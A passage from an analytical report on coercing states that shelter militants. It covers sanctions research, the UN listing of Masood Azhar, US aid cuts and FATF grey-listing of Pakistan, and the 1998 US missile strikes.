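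In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. He thought that force had decided 18 of the others, that in eight the target never conceded what was demanded, that six were trade disputes and that three were too unclear to judge. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the coercer threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible.

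The two results differ so much largely because Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped to produce a result, while Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force. Pape's figure is more useful to a government choosing between sanctions and war. A government that plans to combine sanctions with negotiations and other pressure will learn more from the higher figure, although that figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of what the sanctions contributed.

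The UN sanctions on Libya began too late to be included in either count. They would probably qualify as a success under the economists' test, since Libya handed over the suspects and badly wanted relief. Pape's test is harder to apply, because the oil price and Qaddafi's troubles at home could also explain the handover, and the coercing states made concessions too.

Later studies cover more cases but have not settled the dispute. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 episodes and again finds success in 34 percent. The rate was 51 percent when the coercer wanted a modest change of policy and 31 percent when it wanted a change of regime. The *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* dataset also includes cases in which a government only threatened sanctions. Lists that cover only imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in to the threat, so they may understate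 how effective sanctions are.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of researchers, studied UN sanctions aimed at particular people, goods or activities instead of a whole economy. Its figures are the closest to Libya's situation. It found that such sanctions were effective in changing a target's behaviour only about 10 percent of the time, but effective in constraining what it could do more than a quarter of the time. Libya seems to have shown restraint before it handed over the suspects. The State Department reported in its review of 1998, before the handover, that nobody had implicated Libya in an act of international terrorism for several years.

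## Listing a sheltered leader at the UN: Masood Azhar

China abstained when the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, and no other permanent member vetoed them. China gave Pakistan more support. For ten years it kept the UN from imposing sanctions on Masood Azhar, a Pakistani cleric whose group, Jaish-e-Mohammed, fights India over Kashmir.

Azhar was in an Indian prison until December 1999, when hijackers took an Indian Airlines plane to Kandahar and India freed him in exchange for 155 hostages. He then founded Jaish-e-Mohammed. The UN put the group on its al-Qaeda sanctions list on October 17, 2001, but did not add Azhar until May 1, 2019.

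That list, known as the *1267 list*, grew out of the 1999 resolution on bin Laden and the Taliban. It now covers people and groups linked to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Governments must freeze the assets of those listed, bar them from entering or crossing the country, and stop anyone from supplying them with arms. Unlike the sanctions on Libya, which punished the host state, a 1267 listing penalises the sheltered actor and relies on the host to enforce the penalties at home.

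### How a name gets on the list

A committee of all 15 Security Council members keeps the list. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), any UN member may propose a name. The proposing government files a "statement of case" that explains what the person has done, how he is connected to anyone already listed, and what kind of evidence supports the claim, such as intelligence, court records or his own admissions. It may keep parts of the statement confidential and ask the committee not to reveal who made the proposal.

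The evidence must show that the person is "associated with" al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Financing, recruiting for or otherwise supporting a listed affiliate is enough. The guidelines do not require a criminal charge or conviction, because the sanctions are meant to be preventive.

The committee meets in private and decides by consensus, usually in writing:

1. The chair circulates the proposal, and members have ten working days to respond. If nobody objects, the name goes on the list.
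2. A member that wants more time can place a *hold* on the proposal, giving its reasons. Other members can add holds of their own.
3. A hold can last for six months after the ten days end. In extraordinary circumstances the committee can allow up to three months more.
4. If the time runs out and nobody has objected, the name goes on the list automatically.
5. If a member objects, the proposal fails unless the other members can change its mind or someone takes the matter to the full Security Council.

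A hold can therefore delay a listing for about nine months, and an objection can then stop it. Neither requires a public vote, and outsiders may learn of them only if a government discloses them. A hold lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Council, but this limit doesn't affect China, which has a permanent seat. According to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Revises Its Guidelines* (2016), the committee has revised its rules several times, including in December 2016, so the earlier holds on Azhar were not subject to exactly this text.

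### Ten years of blocked proposals

India first proposed listing Azhar in 2009, a few months after gunmen from another Pakistan-based group, Lashkar-e-Taiba, killed 166 people in Mumbai. It tried again in 2016, after an attack on its Pathankot air base, which it blamed on Jaish. Chronicle India's *Masood Azhar Sanctioned by UNSC Sanctions Committee* (2019) lists another Indian request in 2017, although the United States, Britain and France were the formal sponsors that year.

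| Proposal | Sponsors | Attack that preceded it | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | India | Mumbai, November 2008 | Blocked it |
| 2016 | India, with Western support | Pathankot, January 2016 | Placed a hold, extended it, and objected in December |
| 2017 | United States, Britain, France | Pathankot | Placed a hold in February, extended it, and objected in November |
| 2019 | United States, Britain, France | Pulwama, February 2019 | Placed a hold in March and lifted it on May 1 |

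The change of sponsor helped India because the three Western governments could argue for the listing as committee members and force a vote in the Council. India did not have a seat on the Council in 2016, 2017 or 2019, so it could propose Azhar but do neither of these things.

China called its holds "technical" and said the evidence was inadequate, according to *India's Completed Quest to Put Masood Azhar on the Global Terrorist List* (2019), published by FPRI, an American think tank. China also had strong reasons to help Pakistan, its closest partner in South Asia. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China and shares its rivalry with India. The two countries are also building the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a group of roads, power plants and port facilities worth tens of billions of dollars. Separatists from the Baloch Liberation Army attack these projects, and China depends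 on Pakistani forces to protect them. In September 2025 the separatists killed 32 soldiers in an ambush on a convoy patrolling the corridor, according to the Monitoring Team, the experts who report to the 1267 committee (UN Security Council, 2026). China did not cite any of these interests as a reason for protecting Azhar, but it is reasonable to infer that they influenced the holds.

### What changed in 2019

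On February 14, 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in a convoy at Pulwama, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Jaish claimed responsibility, and within two weeks India and Pakistan had carried out airstrikes against each other. The United States, Britain and France proposed Azhar again on February 27. China placed its hold on March 13, the last of the ten working days. The hold could have lasted until December with an extension.

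This time the sponsors did not wait, and in late March the United States gave Council members a draft resolution to impose the sanctions on Azhar directly. China could still have blocked it, but only by publicly vetoing sanctions on the founder of a group that the UN had listed 17 years earlier. China complained that Washington was undermining the committee's authority. The complaint had some basis in custom, since the committee exists to settle such questions quietly, but the rules allow a member to go to the Council when the committee cannot reach consensus.

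The sponsors also made a concession to China. Dawn (2019) described the outcome as a major diplomatic compromise in which China got the proposal revised. Chronicle India notes that the original request cited the Pulwama attack, but the final reasons for the listing did not. Those reasons, given in the UN Security Council's *Mohammed Masood Azhar Alvi* (2019), also do not mention Kashmir. They are that Azhar founded and financed Jaish, had led an earlier militant group and, in 2008, used recruitment posters to call for volunteers to fight Western forces in Afghanistan.

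This omission mattered to Pakistan, whose foreign ministry said the earlier proposals were meant to malign Pakistan and what it calls the legitimate struggle of the Kashmiris. Pakistan could accept a listing based on al-Qaeda and Afghanistan because that conceded nothing about Kashmir. China lifted its hold on May 1, after seven weeks.

The Western governments used coercive diplomacy on China, the protector, instead of Pakistan, the host. They threatened China with public embarrassment but also agreed to revise the published reasons for the listing. This concession gave up little, since the sanctions are the same whatever reasons the committee publishes. The revised text also let China say that it had responded to better documentation rather than American pressure.

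It is hard to say whether the threat or the concession mattered more. China had held out in private for a decade and gave way about five weeks after the draft resolution appeared, which suggests that publicity mattered a lot. But the Pulwama attack had also brought India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, close to war, and Pakistan was under separate pressure over terrorist financing, so both China and Pakistan had more reason to stop protecting Azhar.

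### Did China have a case on the evidence?

A listing can freeze someone's money indefinitely based on intelligence that he never sees. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, noted in its *January 2007 Monthly Forecast* that human rights organisations, lawyers and many UN members had long criticised the lack of due process. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, because he had had no proper chance to answer the case against him.

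The Council has since made the process fairer. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Human Rights and Targeted Sanctions* (2020) highlights a 2008 resolution that required the committee to publish its reasons, review the names already on the list and improve how it notified the people concerned. It also quotes a legal analysis saying there was "still a long way to go". Listed people can now appeal to an independent Ombudsperson. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members object or one of them refers the question to the Council. But this review happens only after a person is listed, and until then the only check on weak evidence is a committee member willing to hold up the proposal.

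China could also argue that the committee's mandate covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State, not terrorism in general, and that governments will try to use the list against their own enemies. In September 2025 Pakistan and China asked the committee to list the Baloch Liberation Army, a separatist group. Some governments told the Monitoring Team that they saw no association between the group and al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and it was still not listed when the team reported in February 2026. If that objection is proper, China was also entitled to ask for proof about Azhar.

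The published reasons for listing Azhar include nothing from after 2008, so India could have used all of them in its first request. The legal test was also easy to meet, because Azhar had founded and funded a group that China had let the committee list in 2001. The confidential file may have improved over the years, but the only change known to have been made in 2019 removed a reference to an attack. The principle China defended was reasonable but hardly applied to this case, and China's interest in Pakistan explains the ten years of delay much better.

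### Getting past a protector

A committee that works by consensus helps a host state that has a powerful ally. The ally can block a proposal with almost no consequences while the argument stays private, and the sponsors have to start again each time. A draft resolution forces the ally to defend its position in public, and the sponsors could have tried one in 2016 or 2017. They had reasons to hesitate, because a veto would have recorded the Council's failure to act, and Washington needed China's vote on other matters such as North Korea. The tactic also works only if the ally can be embarrassed, and permanent members have openly vetoed resolutions when they cared enough about the state they were protecting.

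The sponsors might also have saved time with a narrower proposal. A listing based only on Azhar's role in Jaish would have had the same legal effect in 2009 as in 2019. But India also wanted the UN to blame him for particular attacks, and it had to give that up to get the listing.

A state that shelters a group can sometimes block a UN listing without help from an ally. Pakistan has an elected seat on the Security Council for 2025 and 2026, which also gives it a seat on the 1267 committee, and its ambassador chairs the separate committee on Taliban sanctions. As a member of the 1267 committee, Pakistan can block a proposal to list a group on its own soil. Any hold it placed would lapse when it left the Council, but an objection would defeat the proposal outright. The 1267 committee added only one name in 2025, and the Monitoring Team warned that the list was failing to keep pace with the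 threat.

### What the listing did

The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2019) announced that Azhar was subject to the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo. These measures added little to what Pakistan was already supposed to do. It had been required to freeze Jaish's funds since 2001, and it had listed Azhar under its own Anti-Terrorism Act years earlier, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *UNSC lists JeM chief Masood Azhar as global terrorist* (2019). The travel ban does not oblige a state to expel its own citizens, and the listing did not require Pakistan to arrest Azhar or hand him over.

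Nobody has good evidence of how much such listings achieve in general. The Soufan Center's *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime* (2024) found that the procedure had become fairer and more precise, but that the Council's understanding of its impact had improved only marginally. The center recommended an independent assessment.

Pakistani police opened three counterterrorism cases involving Azhar in Punjab in 2020 and 2021, and a court in Gujranwala issued a warrant for his arrest on a charge of terrorist financing in January 2021, but he has not stood trial. Pakistan has said since 2021 that he fled to Afghanistan, according to *Pakistan declares Masood Azhar fugitive ahead of FATF meet* (Ranjan, 2026). The Taliban government denied this in September 2026, according to *Taliban denies Pakistan’s claim that India’s most-wanted terrorist Masood Azhar is hiding* (The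 New Indian Express, 2026).

That month Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency named Azhar in its 2026 list of most-wanted terrorists and raised the reward from five million to seven million rupees, roughly $25,000. Ranjan points out that this was shortly before a meeting of the Financial Action Task Force, which had once put Pakistan on its grey list. Indian intelligence sources told the same newspaper that Azhar was hiding in Nawabshah, in the Pakistani province of Sindh. The wanted list gives a home address in the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur, according to IANS's *Pakistan's counterterrorism facade exposed as terrorist Masood Azhar remains at large* (2026). An old address does not prove that the police know where he is, and India, Pakistan and the Taliban all have something to gain from what they say about him. Pakistan's account is especially convenient, because a government cannot be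 accused of being unwilling or unable to arrest a man who has left the country.

Azhar has stayed active, announcing a women's wing of Jaish on October 8, 2025. The Monitoring Team said the wing was meant to support terrorist attacks. In its February 2026 report, the team also relayed one government's statement that Jaish had claimed a series of attacks, and noted a reported link to the November 2025 bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, which killed 15 people. Another government told the team that Jaish was defunct. IANS's *UN panel counters Pakistan's 'JeM defunct' claim, notes group's Red Fort attack* identifies that government as Pakistan and presents the report as a rebuttal, but the team mostly reported the two claims side by side.

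The Red Fort link was later contradicted. In its next report, in August 2026, the team said the attack had been "officially attributed" to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Attack ‘Officially Attributed’ to Al-Qaeda’s AQIS* (2026). The women's wing is better evidence against Pakistan's claim that the group is defunct, because Azhar announced it himself more than six years after the UN listed him.

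## Aid cuts and the FATF grey list: Pakistan

The UN listing penalised Azhar himself, but the Pakistani state faced two other kinds of pressure. The United States had been paying it to act against militants, and stopped most of the military payments in 2018. The same year, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, put Pakistan on its grey list, a public list of countries with weak controls.

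### A host that was also an ally

Pakistan was harder to coerce than Libya because the United States needed its help. Pakistani forces helped capture many al-Qaeda members, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks. Many of the supplies American troops used in landlocked Afghanistan also had to cross Pakistan.

The Afghan Taliban's leaders regrouped in Pakistan after 2001. The Haqqani network, an Afghan group allied with the Taliban, attacked American and Afghan forces from the border region. Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, which fight India, were based deeper inside the country.

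Some evidence suggests that Pakistan could not control its border. Ronald Neumann, the US ambassador in Kabul, blamed the Taliban's resurgence in 2005 on four years of rest in "a sanctuary beyond the reach of either government". Cables in the National Security Archive's *U.S. had "Absolutely No Inclination" to Negotiate with Taliban September 2001* (2010) describe tribal areas that opened briefly to the Pakistani army after 2001, while the tribes feared American firepower, and then closed again.

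Other evidence suggests that Pakistan supported militant groups. The National Security Archive notes that American intelligence documented extensive Pakistani backing for the Taliban and several other militant organisations. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network acted as "a veritable arm" of Pakistan's intelligence service. State weakness also can't explain why Lashkar and Jaish operated for years in Punjab, the province the state controls most firmly.

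Pakistan has always denied sponsoring these groups. General Mahmud told American officials in September 2001 that he wanted to dispel the "misconception" that his country had been in bed with their enemies. Pakistani governments also point out that militants have killed tens of thousands of Pakistanis and that the army has fought several campaigns in the tribal areas. But those campaigns were mainly against groups that attacked Pakistan itself. Pakistan seems to have been willing to fight some militants, unable to defeat others, and unwilling to give up those it found useful against India or in Afghanistan.

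### What Washington asked for in September 2001

On September 12, 2001, Richard Armitage told Mahmud that Pakistan faced "a black-and-white choice, with no grey". The seven requests he presented the next day were more limited. Besides the border controls, fuel cut-off and overflight rights, he asked Pakistan to share intelligence, open its ports, air bases and border positions as needed, and keep condemning the attacks publicly. He also asked it to break relations with the Taliban and stop supporting them if the evidence strongly implicated bin Laden and the Taliban kept sheltering him.

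In the parts of its requests that the National Security Archive has been able to publish, the United States did not mention Lashkar or Jaish. It addressed Taliban rule in Afghanistan, but did not ask Pakistan to arrest Taliban leaders who might flee across the border after losing power. Musharraf said he accepted "without conditions", but he asked whether the Americans meant to attack the Taliban as well as bin Laden, and told them that Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul.

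The United States got much of what it had demanded, including bases and supply routes. But Pakistan still wanted a friendly government in Kabul after the crisis, and the Taliban remained its best means of getting one. Musharraf did not promise to act against the groups fighting India until 2002, after an attack on India's parliament.

### What the money bought

The largest American payments to Pakistan were reimbursements. The Pentagon used Coalition Support Funds to repay Pakistan for logistical and military help to American operations, according to the US government audit office's *Preliminary Observations on the Use and Oversight of U.S. Coalition Support Funds*. The United States provided $20.7 billion between 2002 and 2011, of which $8.9 billion was reimbursement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US cuts aid to Pakistan*. Another $4.8 billion was economic support, most of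 which went into the Pakistani government's budget or paid off its debts to Washington. The Frontier Corps, which did most of the fighting, received only $100 million.

Reimbursement was a poor way to make Pakistan change its policy because it paid for operations already carried out, whether or not they affected the groups that worried Washington most. Cutting it off would also have endangered the help the Americans were buying. Because the payments depended on continued fighting, the army had a financial reason not to finish the fight, although that doesn't prove it held back.

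Congress tried to make US aid conditional on Pakistan's conduct. A 2009 law authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid and required the administration to certify that conduct each year before releasing security aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* (2012). Total aid and reimbursements reached about $4.3 billion in the 2010 financial year. Congress extended the certification requirement to nearly all aid for 2012.

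The administration then waived the conditions. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* records one waiver in September 2012, on national security grounds, and another in February 2013, to allow transfers of major defence equipment. Pakistan had closed the supply routes to Afghanistan for seven months after American aircraft killed 24 of its soldiers in November 2011. It had reopened them only two months before the first waiver. A Pakistani general could reasonably conclude that Washington would not enforce its conditions while it had an army to supply in Afghanistan.

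The payments also failed to buy the capture of bin Laden, whom American forces found in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad in 2011.

### The 2018 suspension

On January 4, 2018, the Trump administration suspended most security aid to Pakistan. Three days earlier, President Trump had tweeted that the United States had "foolishly" given the country more than $33 billion in 15 years and received nothing but "lies & deceit". But the State Department conceded that Pakistan had been helpful "in some instances", according to WGBH's *U.S. suspends most security assistance to Pakistan* (2018). In his total, Trump also counted reimbursements for Pakistan's expenses as gifts.

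The suspension covered at least $900 million, according to Reuters' *US suspends at least $900 million in security aid to Pakistan* (2018). The Pentagon put the Coalition Support Funds for 2017 alone at up to $900 million. DW's *US suspends 'security assistance' to Pakistan* (2018) adds a separate $255 million for buying American military equipment. Civilian aid continued, and officials could make exceptions to the suspension for national security.

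The United States' demand was clearer than most of its earlier ones. Pakistan had to take "decisive action" against the Taliban and the Haqqani network. A Pentagon spokesman told Ferdinando (2018), a Defense Department reporter, that this meant the groups' leaders and attack planners should no longer find safe haven in Pakistan or operate from it. He also stressed that Washington had suspended the money, "not cancelled" it, which left Pakistan something to gain by complying. In September 2018, though, the Pentagon moved $300 million of the suspended money to other uses because it had seen no decisive action.

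Pakistan did not expel the Taliban leaders or the Haqqanis. By 2018 it had less to lose from angering the United States, which had been cutting payments for years, and it could turn to China for arms. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) shows American financing of Pakistan's arms purchases falling from $280 million in 2014 to $242 million in 2017, with none for 2018. Even before the announcement, Pakistan's government had dismissed the idea that it needed to rely on the United States.

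In October 2018 Pakistan freed Abdul Ghani Baradar, a founder of the Taliban whom the United States wanted as a negotiating partner. The aid cut may have encouraged this, but peace talks that might bring the Taliban back into government suited Pakistan anyway. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the Haqqani network's leader became Afghanistan's interior minister, and the groups that the United States had paid Pakistan to fight no longer needed Pakistan's shelter.

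### How FATF lists a country

FATF works mainly through peer review. Officials from other countries check a government's laws against 40 recommendations and visit the country to judge how well its system works in practice, which FATF scores on 11 "immediate outcomes". Pakistan is not a member of FATF. According to the State Bank of Pakistan, the country's central bank, it has belonged since 2000 to the Asia/Pacific Group, a regional body that applies the same standards.

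According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country can come under closer review after a bad evaluation, for example if 20 or more of its 40 ratings are "non-compliant" or "partially compliant". The country then has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it. A member or regional body can also nominate a country because of a specific risk, which gives governments much more discretion.

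If the country makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with it and requires a high-level political commitment to carry the plan out. The country then appears on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. FATF publishes updates after its meetings each February, June and October. Once FATF finds that the country has completed all or nearly all of the plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last. If the team confirms this, FATF removes the country from the list at its next meeting.

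A grey listing imposes no sanctions. FATF asks banks only to take its findings into account when they assess risk, not to apply stricter checks to the country's customers. The penalties come from how banks and others respond to the listing. A foreign bank may ask a Pakistani exporter for more documents, charge more for a transfer, or decline Pakistani business because it involves too much work. The European Union put Pakistan on its own high-risk list in 2018, which required European banks to apply stricter checks. When the International Monetary Fund lent Pakistan $6 billion in 2019, the programme included steps towards getting off the grey list.

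FATF also has a "black list". It calls on every country to apply stricter checks to the countries on that list and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures. The threat of being moved from the grey list to the black list works somewhat like an ultimatum.

Foreign governments spend almost nothing to keep a country on the grey list and need to take no new action when the country stalls, so they can keep up this pressure much longer than they could keep up the flight ban on Libya.

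### Two action plans and a series of deadlines

The United States and its European allies nominated Pakistan for the grey list in February 2018. China and Saudi Arabia objected at first but then relented. That left Turkey as the only objector, and one objection was not enough to block the listing, although it would have been on the UN's 1267 committee.

The June 2018 plan had 27 items. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) groups them under ten headings, among them:

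- action against illegal money transfer businesses and cash couriers;
- investigations and prosecutions aimed at people and groups on the UN's terrorism lists, and at those acting for them;
- sentences heavy enough to deter;
- freezing the assets of everyone on those lists, including land and buildings;
- cutting off resources to facilities and services that listed people own or control.

The last item mattered because Lashkar had run schools, clinics and ambulances through its charities. Most of the headings begin with "demonstrating", so Pakistan had to produce cases and figures as well as new laws.

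| FATF meeting | Pakistan's progress | FATF's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Agreed to a 27-item plan | Put Pakistan on the grey list |
| June 2019 | Missed deadlines in January and May | Told it to finish by October |
| October 2019 | 5 of 27 items largely done | Threatened action if it did not finish by February 2020 |
| February 2020 | 14 of 27 | Extended the deadline to June |
| October 2020 | 21 of 27 | Kept it on the list |
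| February 2021 | 24 of 27 | Kept it on the list |
| June 2021 | 26 of 27 | Kept it on the list and added a second plan |
| October 2021 | 30 of 34 across both plans | Kept it on the list |
| June 2022 | Both plans substantially complete | Ordered a site visit |
| October 2022 | All 34 items | Removed Pakistan |

FATF did not carry out its threats. The Wire reported FATF's June 2019 warning, which came after Pakistan had missed two sets of deadlines, and Dawn's *Pakistan given final lifeline, to remain in FATF grey list* (2019) described a "final lifeline" that October. Four months later, Small Wars Journal reported, FATF cited "recent and notable improvements" and gave Pakistan until June 2020. Repeatedly extending a last chance would normally make a coercer less credible, but each extension also kept Pakistan on the grey list, with whatever harm that did to its economy.

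The second plan came from a 2019 evaluation by the Asia/Pacific Group and dealt mostly with money laundering. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021) asked Pakistan to amend its law on legal cooperation with other countries, penalise companies that hid their real owners, and confiscate more criminal proceeds. Pakistan finished this plan ahead of schedule. It had good reason to think the requirements kept changing as it met them, since FATF announced the second plan when only one item of the first was left. But the new items came from a published evaluation and had their own deadlines, so they were much easier to satisfy than Bush's demand that the Taliban hand over every terrorist.

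A 15-member team visited Pakistan from August 29 to September 5, 2022, according to Daily Times' *After over 4 years, Pakistan removed from FATF's grey list*. On October 21, FATF (2022) announced that Pakistan was off the grey list.

### The prosecution of Hafiz Saeed

Pakistan took longest to meet the demand to show that it was prosecuting "senior leaders and commanders" of groups on the UN's lists. The obvious test was Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, whom India and the United States hold responsible for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan had detained him several times since 2001 and released him each time, most recently in November 2017.

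Police arrested Hafiz Saeed again in July 2019. On February 12, 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a court in Lahore sentenced him to five and a half years for terrorist financing. He received ten more years that November and a further 31 in April 2022, though many of the terms run concurrently. Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, whom India accuses of directing the Mumbai gunmen, was sentenced to five years in January 2021. In 2022 a court convicted Sajid Mir, another alleged planner of the attacks, whom Pakistani officials had earlier reported dead.

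The dates suggest that FATF's review schedule influenced the courts or the prosecutors. The timing is uncomfortable for anyone who wants independent judges, but it is the best evidence that the grey list worked, because years of American money and warnings had not kept Saeed in prison.

The convictions were for raising money and belonging to banned groups, and none of the three men was convicted of murder over Mumbai. This made the convictions easier for Pakistan to accept, because it could imprison Saeed without surrendering him to India or conceding that the state had any part in the attacks. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022) accepted that Pakistan was now prosecuting senior leaders, even though Azhar had not stood trial. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan not yet off the FATF hook* pointed out that other listed men were out of reach by then because they had joined the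 Taliban's government in Kabul.

### Estimates of what the listing cost

In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold compared 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to allow for, and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. But countries tend to be listed when they already have other problems, and their effects are hard to remove completely from the comparison. The data also end before Pakistan's 2018 listing.

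In a 2021 paper for the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab, Naafey Sardar estimated that grey-listing cost Pakistan a total of about $38 billion between 2008 and 2019, mostly through lower spending by households and the government. The total includes Pakistan's earlier spells on the list, though people often quote it as the cost of the 2018 listing alone. It also depends on an assumption about how Pakistan's economy would have grown without the listings. In 2018 and 2019 the country had a currency crisis and then an austerity programme, either of which would have cut spending even if Pakistan had not been listed.

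The grey listing probably did some harm, but nobody has measured it well. Pakistan's leaders badly needed foreign loans at the time, and they may have responded as much to fear of the black list as to losses they could see.

### Did the militant groups get weaker?

Pakistan passed laws, froze assets, convicted leaders and investigated more money laundering. FATF could count these steps, and its inspectors could check the institutions responsible. The inspectors did not set out to measure how many fighters Lashkar and Jaish had, or whether the army still protected either group.

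A group can survive the loss of its bank accounts if it can use cash, new charities or friendly officials. Indian officials say that Lashkar has done so through a political party, the Pakistan Markazi Muslim League. Nanjappa (2026), in *India to corner Pakistan at FATF with evidence of terrorists roaming freely*, reports that the head of the party's Islamabad branch appeared at a funeral with Saeed's son and Lashkar's deputy leader. Indian intelligence officials quoted in Nanjappa's *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF* (2026) say that Jaish fighters share launch sites in Pakistani-controlled Kashmir with Lashkar and a third group. The officials are unnamed and work for a government hostile to Pakistan, and outsiders can easily check only the public appearances.

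Even so, the groups appear to have kept their ability to attack. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Lashkar. A small attack with rifles costs so little that financial controls are unlikely to prevent it. Financial controls can do more against schools, recruitment drives and large training sites, which need steady money and some legal cover. On the available evidence, FATF made it harder for the groups to operate openly and got Pakistan to jail men it had left alone, but did not make the state dismantle the groups.

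The grey listing still achieved more than the aid cuts. Pakistan knew what each item in the action plan required and that completing the plan would end the monitoring, and the pressure fell on the whole economy instead of mainly on the army's budget. FATF also asked for less. Imprisoning a few leaders of anti-India groups was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the Taliban, on whom Pakistan's plans for Afghanistan depended.

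### Was the process political?

Pakistani governments have long accused India of misusing FATF. In June 2021 Foreign Minister Shah Mahmood Qureshi said there was "no justification" for keeping Pakistan on the list with 26 of 27 items complete, and that India wanted to use the forum for "political purposes", according to Profit's *FATF decides to keeps Pakistan on grey list* (2021). An Indian minister then helped his case by claiming that Narendra Modi's government had ensured that Pakistan stayed on the list. Marcus Pleyer, then FATF's president, replied that FATF was a technical body and decided by consensus.

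Both descriptions are partly right. Governments chose to nominate Pakistan, and its quarrels with India and the United States mattered to them. Politics had less influence once the action plan existed. When FATF issued its harshest warning in October 2019, its president was a Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, although China had no wish to punish Pakistan for India's benefit. FATF also removed Pakistan from the grey list in 2022, once it had completed the plan's items, even though Azhar was still free.

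India has been pressing FATF to act against Pakistan again. According to LatestLY's *Exit From Greylist Does Not Give Immunity From Global Scrutiny*, a reporter asked Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, in October 2025 about digital wallets that militants were reportedly using in Pakistan, and she warned that leaving the grey list was "not bullet proof". In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the list, but not Pakistan, and approved an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as its next vice-president, the U.S. Treasury reported. Later that month Pakistan attacked FATF at the United Nations, and India replied that Pakistan was afraid of scrutiny, according to IANS's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan’s attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026).

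India's latest attempt, at the Paris meeting in late October 2026, focused on Azhar. Hindustan Times' *India set to corner Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet* (2026) reported that the case rested on the Taliban's denial that he was in Afghanistan. But FATF's new president, Giles Thomson, said that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). Shufti Pro's *FATF graylists and blacklists* shows that the grey list had 18 entries after the meeting, with no additions, and did not include Pakistan.

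The next full evaluation is probably a bigger risk for Pakistan than India's lobbying, because bad scores could bring the country back under review without a nomination. In 2024 FATF decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with financial assets above $10 billion, which Pakistan easily exceeds. Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency is opening FATF desks across the country to collect data for the evaluators, according to Dunya News' *FIA to establish FATF desks across country* (2026).

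## Limited strikes on the host's territory

Financial pressure on a host can take years to work, but a government whose citizens have just died in an attack usually wants to respond within weeks. An air or missile strike lets it do so without invading. The right target depends on what the government wants to achieve.

| Purpose | Suitable targets | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the sheltered actor's capacity | Leaders, weapons stores and bases that are hard to replace | The group carries out fewer or weaker attacks |
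| Punish the host | Something the host government values, such as air bases | The government changes its policy towards the group |
| Show resolve | Visible places, especially ones the host thought were safe | The host expects more strikes and acts to avoid them |

Governments often want limited strikes both to weaken the group and to put pressure on the host, but the same target rarely does both. An ammunition store in a remote valley may matter a great deal to the group and very little to the host. An air base matters to the host, but bombing it can start a war.

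### The American missile strikes of August 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, including 12 Americans. The next day, CIA director George Tenet told President Clinton's senior advisers that several hundred militants would soon gather at a camp near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and that bin Laden would be among them. According to the 9/11 Commission, the advisers quickly agreed to strike the gathering to kill bin Laden and his chief lieutenants. But White House staff recommended striking even without firm evidence that the leaders were there, so they must also have wanted to show resolve.

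On August 20, thirteen days after the bombings, American ships fired roughly 75 to 80 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about 13 of them at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital, and the rest at camps near Khost. Clinton had removed a Sudanese tannery from the target list. Officials believed that bin Laden owned it, but Clinton saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm.

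Most of the missiles hit their targets but killed no terrorist leaders. According to Tenet's review, 20 to 30 people had died in the camps and the missiles had probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. A State Department cable in a collection from the National Security Archive (2008) puts the dead at about 20 Pakistanis and 15 Arabs. Some of the Pakistanis were apparently there because Pakistan's military intelligence service had been training fighters for Kashmir in one of the camps.

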